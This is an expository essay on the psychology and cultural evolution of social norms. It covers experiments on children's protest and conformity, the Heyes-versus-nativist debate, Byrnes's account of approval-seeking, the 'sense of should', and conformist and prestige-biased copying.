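In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) challenges much of the model and doubts that such games measure what people do elsewhere. She points out that the experimenter is always watching and that players may want to impress him. In more natural settings, Western adults seldom pay to punish a wrong done to a stranger when nobody is looking. People in small-scale societies rarely punish offenders who have not seriously harmed them or their kin. Heyes nevertheless accepts that people have some intrinsic motive to punish, because players also punish when they believe the offender will never find out. This motive may not be specific to norms or to humans, since laboratory rats, mice and hamsters will work for the chance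 to fight.

In a well-known study published in 2007, the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel tested compliance outside the laboratory by counting the unpaid parking fines of United Nations diplomats in New York. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let these diplomats park illegally and ignore the fines. Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption ran up many more unpaid fines than diplomats from countries without one, so something they brought from home restrained some of them even without enforcement. In 2002 the authorities gained the power to confiscate offenders' diplomatic licence plates, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98%.

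The difference between countries fits the idea of internalized norms, although diplomats with clean records may also have feared embarrassment at their own embassies. The drop in 2002 shows how much an outside incentive can add. The worst offenders put convenience ahead of any norm they had about parking in Manhattan.

Chudek and Henrich, in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, report evidence from brain scans that cooperating or punishing in line with local norms activates the same reward circuits as receiving cash. As with the scans of people rating faces, this cannot show whether people value the act as an end or as a means. Chudek and Henrich also report that when people break a promise or hurt someone, brain regions responsible for cognitive control have to override an automatic response. This is some evidence against the idea that people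 comply only after working out what they will gain, because then keeping the promise should take the effort. But a well-practised habit would produce the same result.

### What young children do with a new rule

Before they can talk, infants seem to expect groups to care about conformity. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured 11-month-olds' pupils, which widen with surprise. The infants were surprised when a group rejected someone who had behaved like everyone else, and when it welcomed someone who had behaved differently.

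By the age of three, some children defend rules they have only just learned. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested whether children grasp that there is a right way to do something or merely prefer what they have seen. An adult showed 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds how to get a block into a gutter at the end of a board, either by pushing the block with a bat or by tilting the board. For some tasks, the adult called pushing "daxing" and treated tilting as an accident. For others, the adult presented both actions as equally good. A puppet named Max then arrived and tilted the board. The three-year-olds often objected when tilting was a mistake, with remarks such as "No! It does not go like this!", but rarely when both actions were acceptable.

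In a second experiment, another group of three-year-olds all learned the same game with building blocks. Max then announced either that he would "dax" as well or that he would rather build, and in both cases he built. The children protested far more when he had said he was joining the game, so they were evidently not objecting to building itself. Two-year-olds playing a simpler version showed the same pattern, but they mostly gave Max orders and seldom told him he was doing it wrong.

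Rakoczy and colleagues measured protest because three-year-olds cannot easily explain what they think about rules, but many children who notice a mistake keep quiet. In their study, the children who were most ready to help Max during the warm-up later protested more. *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions* reports that when an adult did something morally wrong, only 16 of 46 children aged three to six protested. Of the 30 who stayed silent, 17 looked uneasy or angry.

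Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, studied compliance instead. They invited 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a pretend tea party. Each child chose a favourite from four items, such as snacks, and then watched what seemed to be a live video call. The person on the screen, a woman for half of the children and a six-year-old girl for the rest, picked one of the less appealing items, such as asparagus. She explained her choice either as a norm ("For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack") or as a preference ("For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack"). Each child heard two norms and two preferences.

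Li and colleagues counted how often children gave up their own favourite for the speaker's. The average was 0.56 times out of two after hearing a norm and 0.37 after hearing a preference. Only the figure for norms was above chance. The difference held for both speakers, so obedience to adults doesn't easily explain it.

The effect was small, however. Children conformed on only 28% of the trials with norms, and at the end of the session they hardly ever protested when a puppet ignored what the speaker had said. The two sentences also differ in several ways, so "we", "always" and "at Duke" may each have had some influence, and a six-year-old may have seemed like an authority to a three-year-old. Still, the experiment gives fairly direct evidence that a few words can lead a small child to give up a treat for an otherwise arbitrary choice.

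Older children come to follow the norms of their own society. A 2020 comparison of eight societies by Bailey House and colleagues found that adults' generosity matched what other members of their society judged to be right. In all eight, children became more responsive to newly stated norms in much the same way during middle childhood, which is also when generosity began to differ between societies.

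Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, studied two peoples who live in the same villages in the Republic of the Congo. The BaYaka are foragers who must share their food with anyone who asks. The Bandongo fish and farm, treat food as a family's private property, and keep track of debts. In two trials, 179 children and adults chose between keeping two sweets and giving one to an anonymous person, once from their own people and once from the other. Children learned their society's norms for sharing with both groups in middle childhood, although Lew-Levy and colleagues had expected them to match adults earlier when sharing with their own people. In interviews, most Bandongo adults remembered learning to share by instruction, and most BaYaka adults by watching and imitating.

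Children raised in quite different ways can evidently acquire a norm at about the same age. But giving away a sweet in front of a researcher doesn't show that a child has internalized the norm.

### Why evolution might favour caring about norms

Chudek and Henrich argue that natural selection favoured people who really cared about norms over people who only pretended to, even though norms often require people to act against their own interests. As human groups accumulated more culture, a person's survival depended increasingly on doing what the neighbours did, such as using the same gesture to warn of a viper. People who quickly recognized and adopted the common practice had an advantage. Once groups also began to punish deviants or refuse them help, people who adopted the local norms avoided this treatment too.

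Punishment can maintain almost any norm, including a useless one. If a village punishes people who don't help dig a well, and everyone will drink from it regardless, the only thing a villager gains by digging is avoiding the penalty. A penalty large enough to keep people digging would also keep them doing anything else that took the same effort. Chudek and Henrich use this argument to explain why some societies maintain practices that help nobody, such as deforming infants' skulls. They think groups with more useful norms tend to spread at the expense of others, but a child can't wait for that to happen, so she does best by adopting whatever rules she finds.

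A person could adopt a group's norms but comply only when someone might catch her breaking them. Chudek and Henrich argue that people who calculate this way make mistakes. They give in to a quick gain or misjudge who is watching, and one such error can ruin a reputation. A person who simply wants to follow the norms avoids that risk.

Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson examined this idea in a computer model, which they published in 2017. Their simulated people decide whether to join in collective work and whether to punish those who don't. Each person inherits a trait, here written η, that determines how much norms matter to her. In its simplest form, what she tries to maximize is:

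utility = (1 − η) × material payoff + η × value of following the norm

Suppose digging leaves her 3 units worse off than staying at home, and the norm gives digging a value of 6. If η is 0.2, digging has a utility of 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 6 = −1.2, and she stays at home. If η is 0.5, its utility is 1.5, and she digs. In the simulation, η starts at 0 for everyone. Selection acts on material results, not on how satisfied people feel, so higher values of η can spread only if caring about norms brings some material benefit.

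Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions. It evolved much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders, and promoting participation alone was not effective. Most simulated people ended up with intermediate values of η. Under some conditions, a few were unaffected by norms and a few others would make extreme sacrifices for the group, regardless of the harm to themselves. This would fit the variety among real people, but the model assumes that genes can adjust how much a person cares about norms in general, so it shows only that such a trait could spread if it existed.

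### Inherited mechanism or cultural invention

Heyes denies that people inherit anything so specific. On her view, genes supply general abilities that many animals share, such as learning from reward, plus small human adjustments, such as more attention to faces and greater sensitivity to social rewards. These are enough to make a small child behave well and object when others don't. Older people also think about norms in terms of what others expect and what one ought to do. Heyes calls this way of thinking a "cognitive gadget", a mental skill that, like reading, children build from general abilities with other people's help, and that cultural evolution has shaped over many generations.

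Sripada, Stich, Chudek and Henrich think people inherit mechanisms dedicated to norms, a view called nativism about norm psychology. They point out that norms exist in every society, that children infer rules from a single demonstration, and that children get angry at rule-breakers without being taught to. Some of this anger is also hard to redirect. In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, an adult showed children how to punish a doll that had done nothing wrong. Children of that age usually imitate adults faithfully, but most in the study instead punished the doll that had behaved badly.

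Heyes answers most of this. Societies with similar problems may all have invented norms independently. Reading also matters in many societies, yet nobody inherits a mechanism for it. Children may learn norms without lessons, from the attitudes adults reveal in casual remarks and angry outbursts. Even intrinsic motivation can come from ordinary learning. If adults smile at a Victorian child for standing up whenever one of them enters the room, the feeling of standing up at that moment eventually becomes pleasant in itself. This is the same conditioned reinforcement as in Rigoli's rats, applied to an action instead of a cue.

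Heyes explains the protests at Max in a similar way. Children dislike surprises, and they have learned that "No!" and "Stop!" make people change what they are doing. This explanation can even cover the building-block experiment, because a puppet that says it will dax leads the child to expect daxing. Heyes proposes a test in which children are rewarded, before Max arrives, for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If protest comes from general learning, they should then object when Max copies the adult, but if it comes from a grasp of rules, the rewards should make little difference.

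Heyes's best positive evidence is that people confuse what is common with what is right. When experimenters told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listened to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to another, and some said it wasn't allowed. A mechanism dedicated to norms should separate the two better. The tea party fits this pattern, since the speaker mentioned only what people at Duke "always" do. A nativist could reply that common practices usually are norms, so it makes sense to treat them as norms when in doubt. Heyes regards this as an evasion unless nativists can say when such mistakes would have helped our ancestors.

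Critics of cognitive gadgets object that if thinking about norms was so useful for so long, genes that made it easier to learn should have spread until the gadget became an instinct. Heyes replies that such genes would have brought little benefit if children could learn it reliably and with little effort from others. Biologists have also looked for this kind of genetic change in how people learn to fear snakes. Genes do make snakes attract attention, but Heyes argues that people then learn to fear snakes the same way they learn to fear flowers, and that the fear fades just as fast. In Byrnes's spider example, a crude innate detector likewise feeds a general learning process.

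Heyes cites differences between upbringings as evidence that culture builds the gadget. Children in China begin at age three to favour people they have seen helping others, while children in Germany begin at five. Children also use words like "must" and "should" more often if their parents do. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an inherited norm mechanism could also mature sooner in a child who hears more about norms. Better nutrition brings puberty forward, but that doesn't mean food contains the instructions for puberty. Heyes's criticisms of the nativists are more convincing than her evidence for the alternative, and neither side has yet done the experiments that would distinguish the two explanations.

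How much culture can change people depends on who is right. If the nativists are right, culture supplies the rules, but people already have the motive to follow them. If Heyes is right, culture also builds some of the motives. In her account, a child starts with vague feelings of arousal that are pleasant or unpleasant, and learns from other people to experience some of them as guilt, shame or righteous anger. These emotions then motivate the child in their own right. They would still belong to Byrnes's learning subsystem and depend on innate rewards such as the pleasure of a smile, but genes would not have specified them.

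We can imagine a child raised by people who smile and frown at what she does but never talk about what anyone ought to do. Nativists would expect her to infer rules anyway and feel bound by them. Heyes would expect her to behave well, enjoy doing the usual thing and dislike seeing others depart from it, but to have no idea that anybody has done wrong.

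## The desire for approval as the link between drives and norms

The smiles and frowns around that child matter to her because she wants people to be pleased with her. Byrnes thinks this wish is innate and proposes that caring about norms grows out of it. If he is right, people need no separate innate motive for following rules, because an innate reward for being thought well of can motivate them to follow them.

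### From a friend's smile to pride

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem has a compassion circuit, which makes people feel good when someone they like feels good. If Nadia likes Ahmed, she feels a little pleasure when she sees him enjoy his lunch, a pleasure Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. The circuit responds most strongly at moments such as when Ahmed has just met her eye, and he is very often thinking about her then. Her pleasure therefore often comes from Ahmed feeling good while thinking about her, a special case that Byrnes calls Approval Reward.

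On this account, some people's approval counts more than others'. Nadia finds Ahmed's approval more rewarding if she sees him as a friend, and if meeting him makes her heart beat faster, as meeting an important person does. Byrnes therefore speaks of "friends and idols". If Nadia sees Ahmed as an enemy, the effect reverses, so she enjoys his misery and likes provoking him.

Even when Ahmed isn't in the room, picturing his pleased face can give Nadia a fainter version of the reward she would get from seeing it, just as hearing about a spider can set off the alarm that a real spider would. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone important to him praises one of his essays, he feels an urge to reread it at once, and he thinks he half imagines that person reading and liking each paragraph.

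Byrnes thinks this imagined approval is much of what we call pride, and that it also shapes how people see themselves. Thinking about a pain in your knee is different from thinking of yourself as someone with a bad knee, because the second thought includes how you look from outside. Such thoughts tend to feel good when they show something your friends and idols admire. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. Among people who admire walkers, he will say he missed his walk because he is addicted to a book, while among people who admire readers, he will say restlessness kept him from reading. He has the same two desires in both groups, but he regards the admired one as really his own and will use willpower to support it.

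The brain circuit is conjecture. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes the groups of neurons involved as hypothesized. He inferred them from general ideas about how brains learn and from everyday behaviour, and as far as he knows, nobody has identified the cells that would mark someone as friend or enemy. His claims about imagined audiences and self-image rest largely on introspection. It might be easier to test his suspicion that some sociopaths have bodies that react unusually weakly, which would weaken both Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward but leave hunger at normal strength. Finding that pattern would support his link between arousal and social rewards but would not show that his circuit exists.

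### Why the target can be almost anything

Approval Reward depends on whether Ahmed is pleased with Nadia, whatever his reason. He may admire honesty, ruthlessness or clean shirts. Genes therefore only have to make a friend's pleasure rewarding, and Nadia will learn to value whatever she is doing or thinking about when Ahmed is pleased with her or she imagines that he is.

The desire for approval also explains why people don't adopt every norm they meet. Thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and may break the norms of forty-year-olds on purpose. Byrnes thinks that people who pride themselves on ignoring convention have usually taken their norms from someone else, perhaps a film character or a historical figure. People can also seek approval by doing something new. The first person to wear a new style isn't following an existing norm, but she still hopes her friends will like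 it.

When people enjoy something partly because others enjoy it, a group can come to care deeply about something none of its members would have chosen alone. But disapproval does not always change what someone wants, because people can find other ways to stop it hurting. A boy whose parents sneer at skateboarding can avoid the subject, decide their opinion doesn't matter, or spend his time with people who think skateboarding is cool, so his parents may lose their influence over him before they change his mind.

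### Two ways to become proud of knowing about wine

In the cases so far, a person admires others first and then comes to want something new. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls this the "person-first" pathway. He also describes a "desire-first" pathway, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the person-first pathway, Bob's best friends or favourite celebrities think wine is wonderful. When he talks about it, his friends are visibly delighted, and he finds that rewarding. Later he can imagine their reaction while he studies a wine list alone, and knowing about wine becomes part of his self-image.

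On the desire-first pathway, Bob starts out loving drinking wine. When he meets someone who talks about it with passion, he gets excited, and the excitement blends into admiration for the speaker. His taste for wine thus influences whom he admires, and because these people would admire a connoisseur, Approval Reward then works as before.

Byrnes suggests that Bob's enthusiasm may also affect what he imagines other people feel. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the final opponent in a video game. The adult watches, but says both before and after that he doesn't care, and the boy still beams. Byrnes used to explain such cases as a mistaken belief that other people share one's interests. He now leans towards some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts, which could persist even when a person knows better, but he is still unsure of the details.

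Byrnes regards the pathways as two ends of a spectrum, and many real cases will be mixed. The boy who eats chili to impress his uncles starts near the person-first end, since he dislikes the burn. Byrnes places himself near the other end. He thinks he came to take pride in being honest and clear because he hates being confused and loves understanding things. He is also interested in this possibility for AI.

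The desire-first pathway makes a person's own dispositions more important. Two sisters in the same house may admire different people because they already enjoy different things, and each may then absorb the norms of the people she admires. Culture still has to supply the things to enjoy and the people to admire, such as wine and wine connoisseurs. Telling the pathways apart requires knowing whether the liking or the admiration came first, and Byrnes offers anecdotes about this rather than measurements.

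### How anger at rule-breakers could begin

Approval Reward explains fairly easily why people follow norms, but less clearly why they punish others for breaking them. Byrnes first suggested that people criticize dishonesty partly to associate themselves with honesty in the minds of those they admire. A reader objected that this works only if everyone already knows that people punish what they dislike. Otherwise, onlookers would learn nothing about someone's values from seeing her scold a liar, and she would earn no approval. If approval were the only motive, nobody would punish first, so nobody would have an example to learn from. Sympathy for victims might explain the first punishments for harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

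Byrnes replied with a two-step story. In the first step, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Each time Beth argues for sushi, Alice's evening gets a little worse, so Alice begins to see Beth as an enemy and gets angry with her. No norm is involved, and Alice isn't trying to impress anyone.

In the second step, people have learned from watching many such quarrels that an angry person usually dislikes what the other person is doing. Carol admires Doris, who likes baggy jeans. When Ella wears tight ones, Carol mocks her. Doris infers that Carol loves baggy jeans, and Carol enjoys the approval she expects from Doris. Carol may even work herself up into real anger.

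The reply answers the objection if the first step works, but Byrnes says he hasn't worked out in detail how a friend comes to seem like an enemy. The second step can explain why three-year-olds protested when Max the puppet played a game wrongly only if the children already associated correcting people with approval. Heyes needs to assume only that they dislike surprises and have learned what "No!" does. Punishers in Fehr and Gächter's anonymous game had no fellow player to impress, so Byrnes would have to explain their behaviour by anger at losing money or by an imagined audience.

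### Approval as ordinary reinforcement

A simpler theory treats approval and disapproval as ordinary reinforcement. Praise makes a child more likely to repeat an action and scolding makes her less likely to, just as food and pain do. Under this theory, norms can spread without self-image, imagined audiences or any mental mechanism dedicated to rules.

Learning from approval is often safer than learning from the direct consequences of one's actions. A child who eats a poisonous mushroom may die, but a shout from her mother only frightens her. Approval also comes sooner. If a crop fails, the farmer may not know whether to blame his planting, the seed, the soil or the weather, but an experienced neighbour can frown at his planting while he is still doing it. Boyd and Richerson counted reinforcement among the burdensome ways of learning alone, but reinforcement from other people avoids much of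 that burden.

This arrangement works only if the neighbour wants the farmer to succeed. Parents usually want their children to succeed, and the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of early human life suggests how wider groups could have begun to share an interest. Sterelny argues that our ancestors were hunting together by about 1.8 million years ago. When someone took too much meat, everyone else could see it and got less. They could resent this without any existing norm, just as Alice was angry about the pizza, and their resentment gave parents a reason to praise children for taking a fair share.

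Castro and Toro, who study approval in cultural evolution, seem to regard sensitivity to it as a special adaptation. But babies might learn to value approval through conditioned reinforcement. A contented parent tends to come with milk, warmth and touch, and an angry one with loud noises. A baby who learns this could come to want people to be pleased for its own sake. Approval Reward would then be learned, contrary to Byrnes's view. Conditioned reinforcers usually fade without the original reward, but this one would keep being renewed because pleased people are kinder than angry ones throughout life.

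Divination shows how approval might preserve a practice that people can't easily test. Kantu farmers in Kalimantan, Borneo, use bird omens to decide where to plant. Henrich conjectures that this helps them by making their choices random, since farmers otherwise tend to favour recently flooded land, mistakenly believing it won't flood again soon. Farmers can't learn much about the omens from one bad harvest, because someone may have performed the ritual wrongly. But a farmer's neighbours think him sensible if he consults the birds and not if he tries another method. Their approval could be enough to keep the practice going, although nobody has yet measured whether it is.

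### The sense of should

Adam Smith thought people want to be approved of and also want to deserve approval. Byrnes thinks the second wish grows out of the first, as people imagine approval and build a self-image around it. But Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, trace the feeling of obligation to a separate source. They distinguish reputation-seeking, in which a person seeks praise or avoids blame, from a "sense of should", the feeling that she has to do what others expect. They reserve "moral obligation" for acting on a personal value even when it goes against those expectations, as when someone tells a painful truth.

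Their theory begins with energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and Theriault and colleagues argue that processing surprises is one of its expenses. Suppose Amelia greets her neighbour every morning, and one day she walks past in silence. He is surprised, revises his idea of her, and starts behaving differently. Amelia can no longer predict him as well, so she gets more surprises too. In simplified form:

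Amelia's prediction error ∝ |b − p|

Here *b* is what Amelia does, *p* is what her neighbour predicted she would do, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The larger the gap between *b* and *p*, the more his behaviour changes and the harder he becomes to predict. Surprises also put her body on alert, which often feels unpleasant. After enough such experiences, she feels uneasy before she breaks an expectation. This unease is, they write, "a punishment that Amelia's brain literally inflicts on itself", so nobody else has to threaten or punish her.

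In this theory, as in Byrnes's, the expectations can be almost anything. A father can influence his children just by letting them know what he expects, even if they have no inheritance to lose. But Theriault and colleagues think children learn the sense of should, because they must first become able to predict people and work out what people expect of them.

For evidence, Theriault and colleagues point to a trust game by Chang and colleagues. An investor could give money to a trustee, the experimenters multiplied it, and the trustee could return any amount or keep everything without reprisal. Trustees generally returned what they thought the investor expected. Chang and colleagues modelled what a trustee tries to maximize as:

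utility = money kept − θ × (amount he thinks the investor expects − amount he returns)

The number θ measures how much the trustee minds returning less than the investor expects. Suppose he has 40 units and thinks the investor expects 20. If θ is 1.5, keeping everything has a utility of 40 − 1.5 × 20 = 10, and returning 20 has a utility of 20, so he returns 20. If θ is 0.5, keeping everything has a utility of 30, so he keeps everything. The model describes his choices but not the reason for them. Byrnes could say that the trustee returns money because he imagines the investor's disappointment, and this would produce the same payments.

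The link between surprise and obligation is also looser than the formula suggests. Theriault and colleagues leave open how prediction error translates into energy use, and they grant that people enjoy some surprises, such as jokes and presents. They also grant that Amelia may sometimes know exactly how her neighbour will react. In those cases, she loses little by breaking an expectation. *The epistemic value of conformity* (Tummolini and Pezzulo, 2021) describes the sense of should as intrinsically fragile because it is a motive concerned with knowledge. Someone who conforms only to keep other people predictable has less reason to conform once she can predict them anyway.

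### A norm that nobody will see anyone keep

A man camping alone finishes a tin of beans. He could hide the tin under a rock where nobody would ever find it, but he rinses it and carries it home. Sripada and Stich can explain this by saying that he has an innate motive to follow the norm against littering, even without an audience. The other theories also have to explain why he follows the norm when nobody would know if he broke it.

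Byrnes thinks Approval Reward would still have some effect on a man who litters where nobody can see him, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which somebody caught him. Knowing that he is unobserved doesn't remove the discomfort at once, just as knowing that a spider is sealed in a box doesn't immediately calm someone sitting on the box. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues both sides of whether anything more lasting is involved. As a pessimist, he worries that honesty depends on a slim chance of getting caught, and that people without social contact do start behaving badly. As an optimist, he observes that he fears being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right. Pride in being honest explains this better than fear of disapproval.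 He concludes that such pride can survive without observers, but only under certain conditions.

If the camper's habit comes only from reinforcement, it should weaken over many solitary trips on which nobody praises or scolds him. Steven Hassan, a former cult member who writes about cults, advises families to get a relative away from the group for a while, because members can come to see their beliefs as irrational once they are apart from it. His observation fits the reinforcement theory, but it also fits Byrnes's, since a person away from the group may find new people to admire.

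The sense of should gives the camper little reason to carry the tin, because a neighbour who never learns about it can't be surprised. He might feel uneasy out of habit, or he might be acting on moral obligation, which the 2021 version of the theory left out. Theriault (now Theriault-Brown) has since extended the theory to such cases, suggesting in *Our brains use morality to save energy* that people may die for a cause because abandoning their deepest principles would force the brain to rebuild its whole model of who they are. Similarly, the camper would be carrying the tin to stay predictable to himself, which is close to Byrnes's account of self-image but doesn't involve admirers.

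Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini found in an experiment that when nobody is watching, people are more inclined to comply with others' expectations if they see those expectations as legitimate. This is hard to explain with a theory based only on prediction, since breaking an unfair expectation surprises people as much as breaking a fair one.

Suppose a hiking club taught the camper to carry out his rubbish, and he now despises its members. Byrnes would expect his pride in the habit to weaken, unless he admires someone else who would approve or loves clean hillsides for his own reasons. If the reinforcement theory is right, his opinion of the club would matter less than how many trips he has made alone. If the original sense of "should" is his main motive, he would still feel pressure to carry out his rubbish when club members are present, even though he despises them, but much less when he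 is alone.

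## Copying the majority and copying the admired

The camper learned to carry out his rubbish from a hiking club, but he has probably also met hikers who bury theirs. Children also see adults do different things, and they can't copy all of them. Theorists of cultural evolution think people follow rough rules about whom to copy, often without noticing. The best-known rules are to copy what most people do and to copy people whom others admire. Either rule could determine which of many possible targets a drive comes to aim at.

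### More than the majority's share

Suppose 70% of the adults in a village season their beans with chili and 30% with herbs. A girl who copies one adult at random has a 70% chance of learning to use chili. If every child does the same, most will use chili without trying to follow the majority. In conformist transmission, a learner's chance of adopting the more common behaviour is greater than the share of people who do it, so the girl's chance of using chili might be 80%.

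Boyd and Richerson turned this idea into a formula in 1985. Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues (2022), in *Conformity in mate choice*, treat it as the standard model:

p′ = p + D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here *p* is the share of people who already have the behaviour, and p′ is the chance that a learner adopts it, which is also its expected share among the next set of learners. D is the strength of the bias, from 0 (random copying) to 1. The term (2p − 1) is positive for a majority and negative for a minority, so it sets the direction. The term p(1 − p) is largest when the village is evenly split. It falls to zero when everyone does the same thing, because learners then have nothing else to copy.

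The formula describes a learner who watches three people. If all three use chili, so does she. If two of them do, random copying would give her a two-thirds chance of using it, and the bias adds D/3. With D = 0.3, her chance rises from about 67% to 77%. Averaging over every group of three she might watch gives the formula.

Suppose 60% of people in one village and 40% in another have the same behaviour. With the same D, one round of learning moves those figures to 61.4% and 38.6%. Each round starts from the previous round's figures, so after ten rounds the villages are at about 83% and 17%. The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to about 66, even though the behaviour is no better or worse than the alternative. Random copying would, on average, have left both villages at their starting percentages.

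A learner who sees only three people often misjudges what the majority does, so this formula can describe only mild conformity. Even with D = 1, it raises 60% only to 64.8%. Nöbel and colleagues therefore suggest a more flexible one:

p′ = p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)

A 60% share becomes 77% if β is 3 and 55% if β is 0.5. When β is 0.5, learners still adopt the common behaviour more often than the rare one, but the majority shrinks each time and eventually disappears. So a preference for the majority keeps a tradition going only if it is disproportionate.

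### Asch's experiments and the durian

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch ran the experiments that most people associate with the word "conformity". He gave people an easy visual task and let them hear others agree on a plainly wrong answer, and many went along. Asch showed that a majority can override what a person sees for herself, but he didn't show conformist transmission. To show that, an experimenter has to vary the size of the majority and check whether people follow it more often than random copying would predict. Someone with no opinion to give up, such as a small child learning to season beans, can be a conformist in Boyd and Richerson's sense without feeling any pressure.

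Asch's participants may also have been merely complying with the group. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard called this pressure normative influence and distinguished it from informational influence, in which other people's behaviour is evidence about the world. Nöbel and colleagues illustrate informational influence with a tourist in South-East Asia who comes across durian, a fruit that smells awful. Nobody will think less of him for refusing it, but he tries it because so many people eat it that he thinks it probably tastes better than it smells.

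At that point the majority has changed only his belief. He may come to love durian, but he would have to eat some first, like the boy who ate chili to impress his uncles. Value shaping would be more direct, since each person he sees enjoying the fruit could slightly raise its value to him. The majority would then have more influence because there are more of them, but that alone would not make their influence disproportionate.

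### When people conform, and how much

Copying the majority should be most useful to newcomers. If the locals have had time to find out what works, a newcomer can avoid years of mistakes by doing what most of them do. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast seem to benefit in this way. Neighbouring communities use different stone or wooden hammers to crack the same nuts. Females often move between communities, but the differences persist because the newcomers adopt the local method.

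Copying the majority works badly just after conditions have changed for everyone, since the majority may still be doing what used to work. It also works badly for people sharing a limited supply of food, who would do better to look away from the crowd.

Experiments on people partly confirm these predictions. According to a review by Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, participants conform mainly when they move into a new group, and less when the environment changes for the whole group at once. But some participants don't conform at all, and people generally conform less than would earn them the most. This weakens any argument that relies on the formula. If many learners have a D of zero, or trust their own experience, villages will diverge more slowly than in the example, and a steady flow of migrants could keep the villages alike.

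### Admiration as payment for lessons

A learner can also look for the best person to copy. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, use the example of someone watching a game of ping-pong. If she copies the grip of the player who scores more points, she is copying success. If she can't follow the scoring and instead copies the player whom other learners crowd around, she is showing prestige bias, a preference for copying people whom others respect and attend to.

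Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that prestige exists because people learn from each other. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, retell the account in three steps. As our ancestors became better at social learning, they benefited from working out who was most worth learning from. Learners then had to compete for the company of the best hunters and healers, so they offered help, praise and gifts in return for being allowed to watch. This behaviour then helped others choose whom to learn from. For example, a boy who can't yet tell a skilled hunter from a lucky one can see which hunter the older boys follow around.

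People also defer to those who can hurt them. This is called dominance, and humans share it with many other animals. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, describe deference to dominance as coerced and deference to prestige as freely given. The lord in Rigoli and Lennon's example had dominance, and a serf might obey him for a lifetime without wanting to be like him. In university sports teams, dominance and prestige were unrelated, and the prestigious players tended to be kind people whose advice others sought on many topics.

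The account also explains how admired people could pass on values that have little to do with their skill. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl who wants to become a great hunter and studies the best one in her community. He leaves early, eats a lot of carrots, says a quick prayer before he shoots, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. She can't tell which of these habits helps, and perhaps he can't either, so it is safest for her to copy most of them. She then picks up the useful habits along with the irrelevant ones, and she might take on his generosity or his contempt for farmers in the same way.

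Copying prestigious people makes sense only if they are more skilled, and the field evidence is mixed. In one study, the Tsimane, an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, were asked to name the important men in their villages. They named 72% of these men for holding formal positions and only 2.5% for being knowledgeable, and men with more personal prestige didn't know more about medicinal plants. Another study of the Tsimane found a strong link between hunting ability and respect. Among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, men with a reputation as good hunters could shoot more accurately, pull a stronger bow and recognize more animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that in several other studies, people were asked only who they thought was knowledgeable. Such studies can't test whether prestigious people are more skilled, since being thought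 knowledgeable is part of having prestige.

### Ten seconds of attention

In *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (2012), Chudek, Heller and colleagues tested whether young children use other people's attention to choose whom to copy. They showed 23 three- and four-year-olds a video of two adults playing with the same toy in different ways. Two bystanders came in and watched one of the adults for ten seconds, ignoring the other. In further clips, the adults appeared separately and made different choices, such as which drink to have or how to use another toy. The children were then given the same choices.

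Children copied the adult whom bystanders had watched, rather than the one they had ignored, in roughly 60% of their choices. The corresponding odds ratio, 2.37, sounds larger because it compares the odds of copying the watched adult with the odds of copying the ignored one. The effect appeared for toys and for food and drink, but not when the adults used the same new word for different objects.

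In a second experiment with 48 children, the bystanders watched one of two women either using objects or eating and drinking. Children later copied the watched woman 69% of the time when the choice was of the same kind, but only 52% of the time, no better than chance, when it was of the other kind. Chudek and colleagues take this as evidence against the explanation that the bystanders merely made one woman more noticeable, since that should have increased her influence over both kinds of choice.

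The children didn't seem to know what had influenced them. Fewer than half would say which woman the bystanders had looked at, and only 12 of those 22 were right. They also didn't prefer the watched woman as a playmate. Byrnes's account of approval depends on liking or admiring someone, so it doesn't easily explain why these children copied her.

Heyes (2017) argues in *When does social learning become cultural learning?* that ordinary attention can explain even the difference between toys and food. Children follow other people's gaze, so they would have looked at the watched woman, not the other. Experiments with lifeless objects show that when people attend to one of two things and ignore the other, they later attend less to the ignored one and like it less. The children would therefore have kept attending more to the watched woman. On this account, a video of people playing also made them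 want to play, and a video of people eating made them want to eat. When the next choice suited their mood, they were keener to join in, and their attention to the watched woman affected what they did.

This is a complicated explanation for a simple result, but Heyes is right that the experiment doesn't rule it out. A fairer test would compare two activities that appeal to the same motive, such as two kinds of drawing. The effect also may not be general, since a later study with more children found they were no more likely to copy pointless actions from a high-prestige adult than from a low-prestige one.

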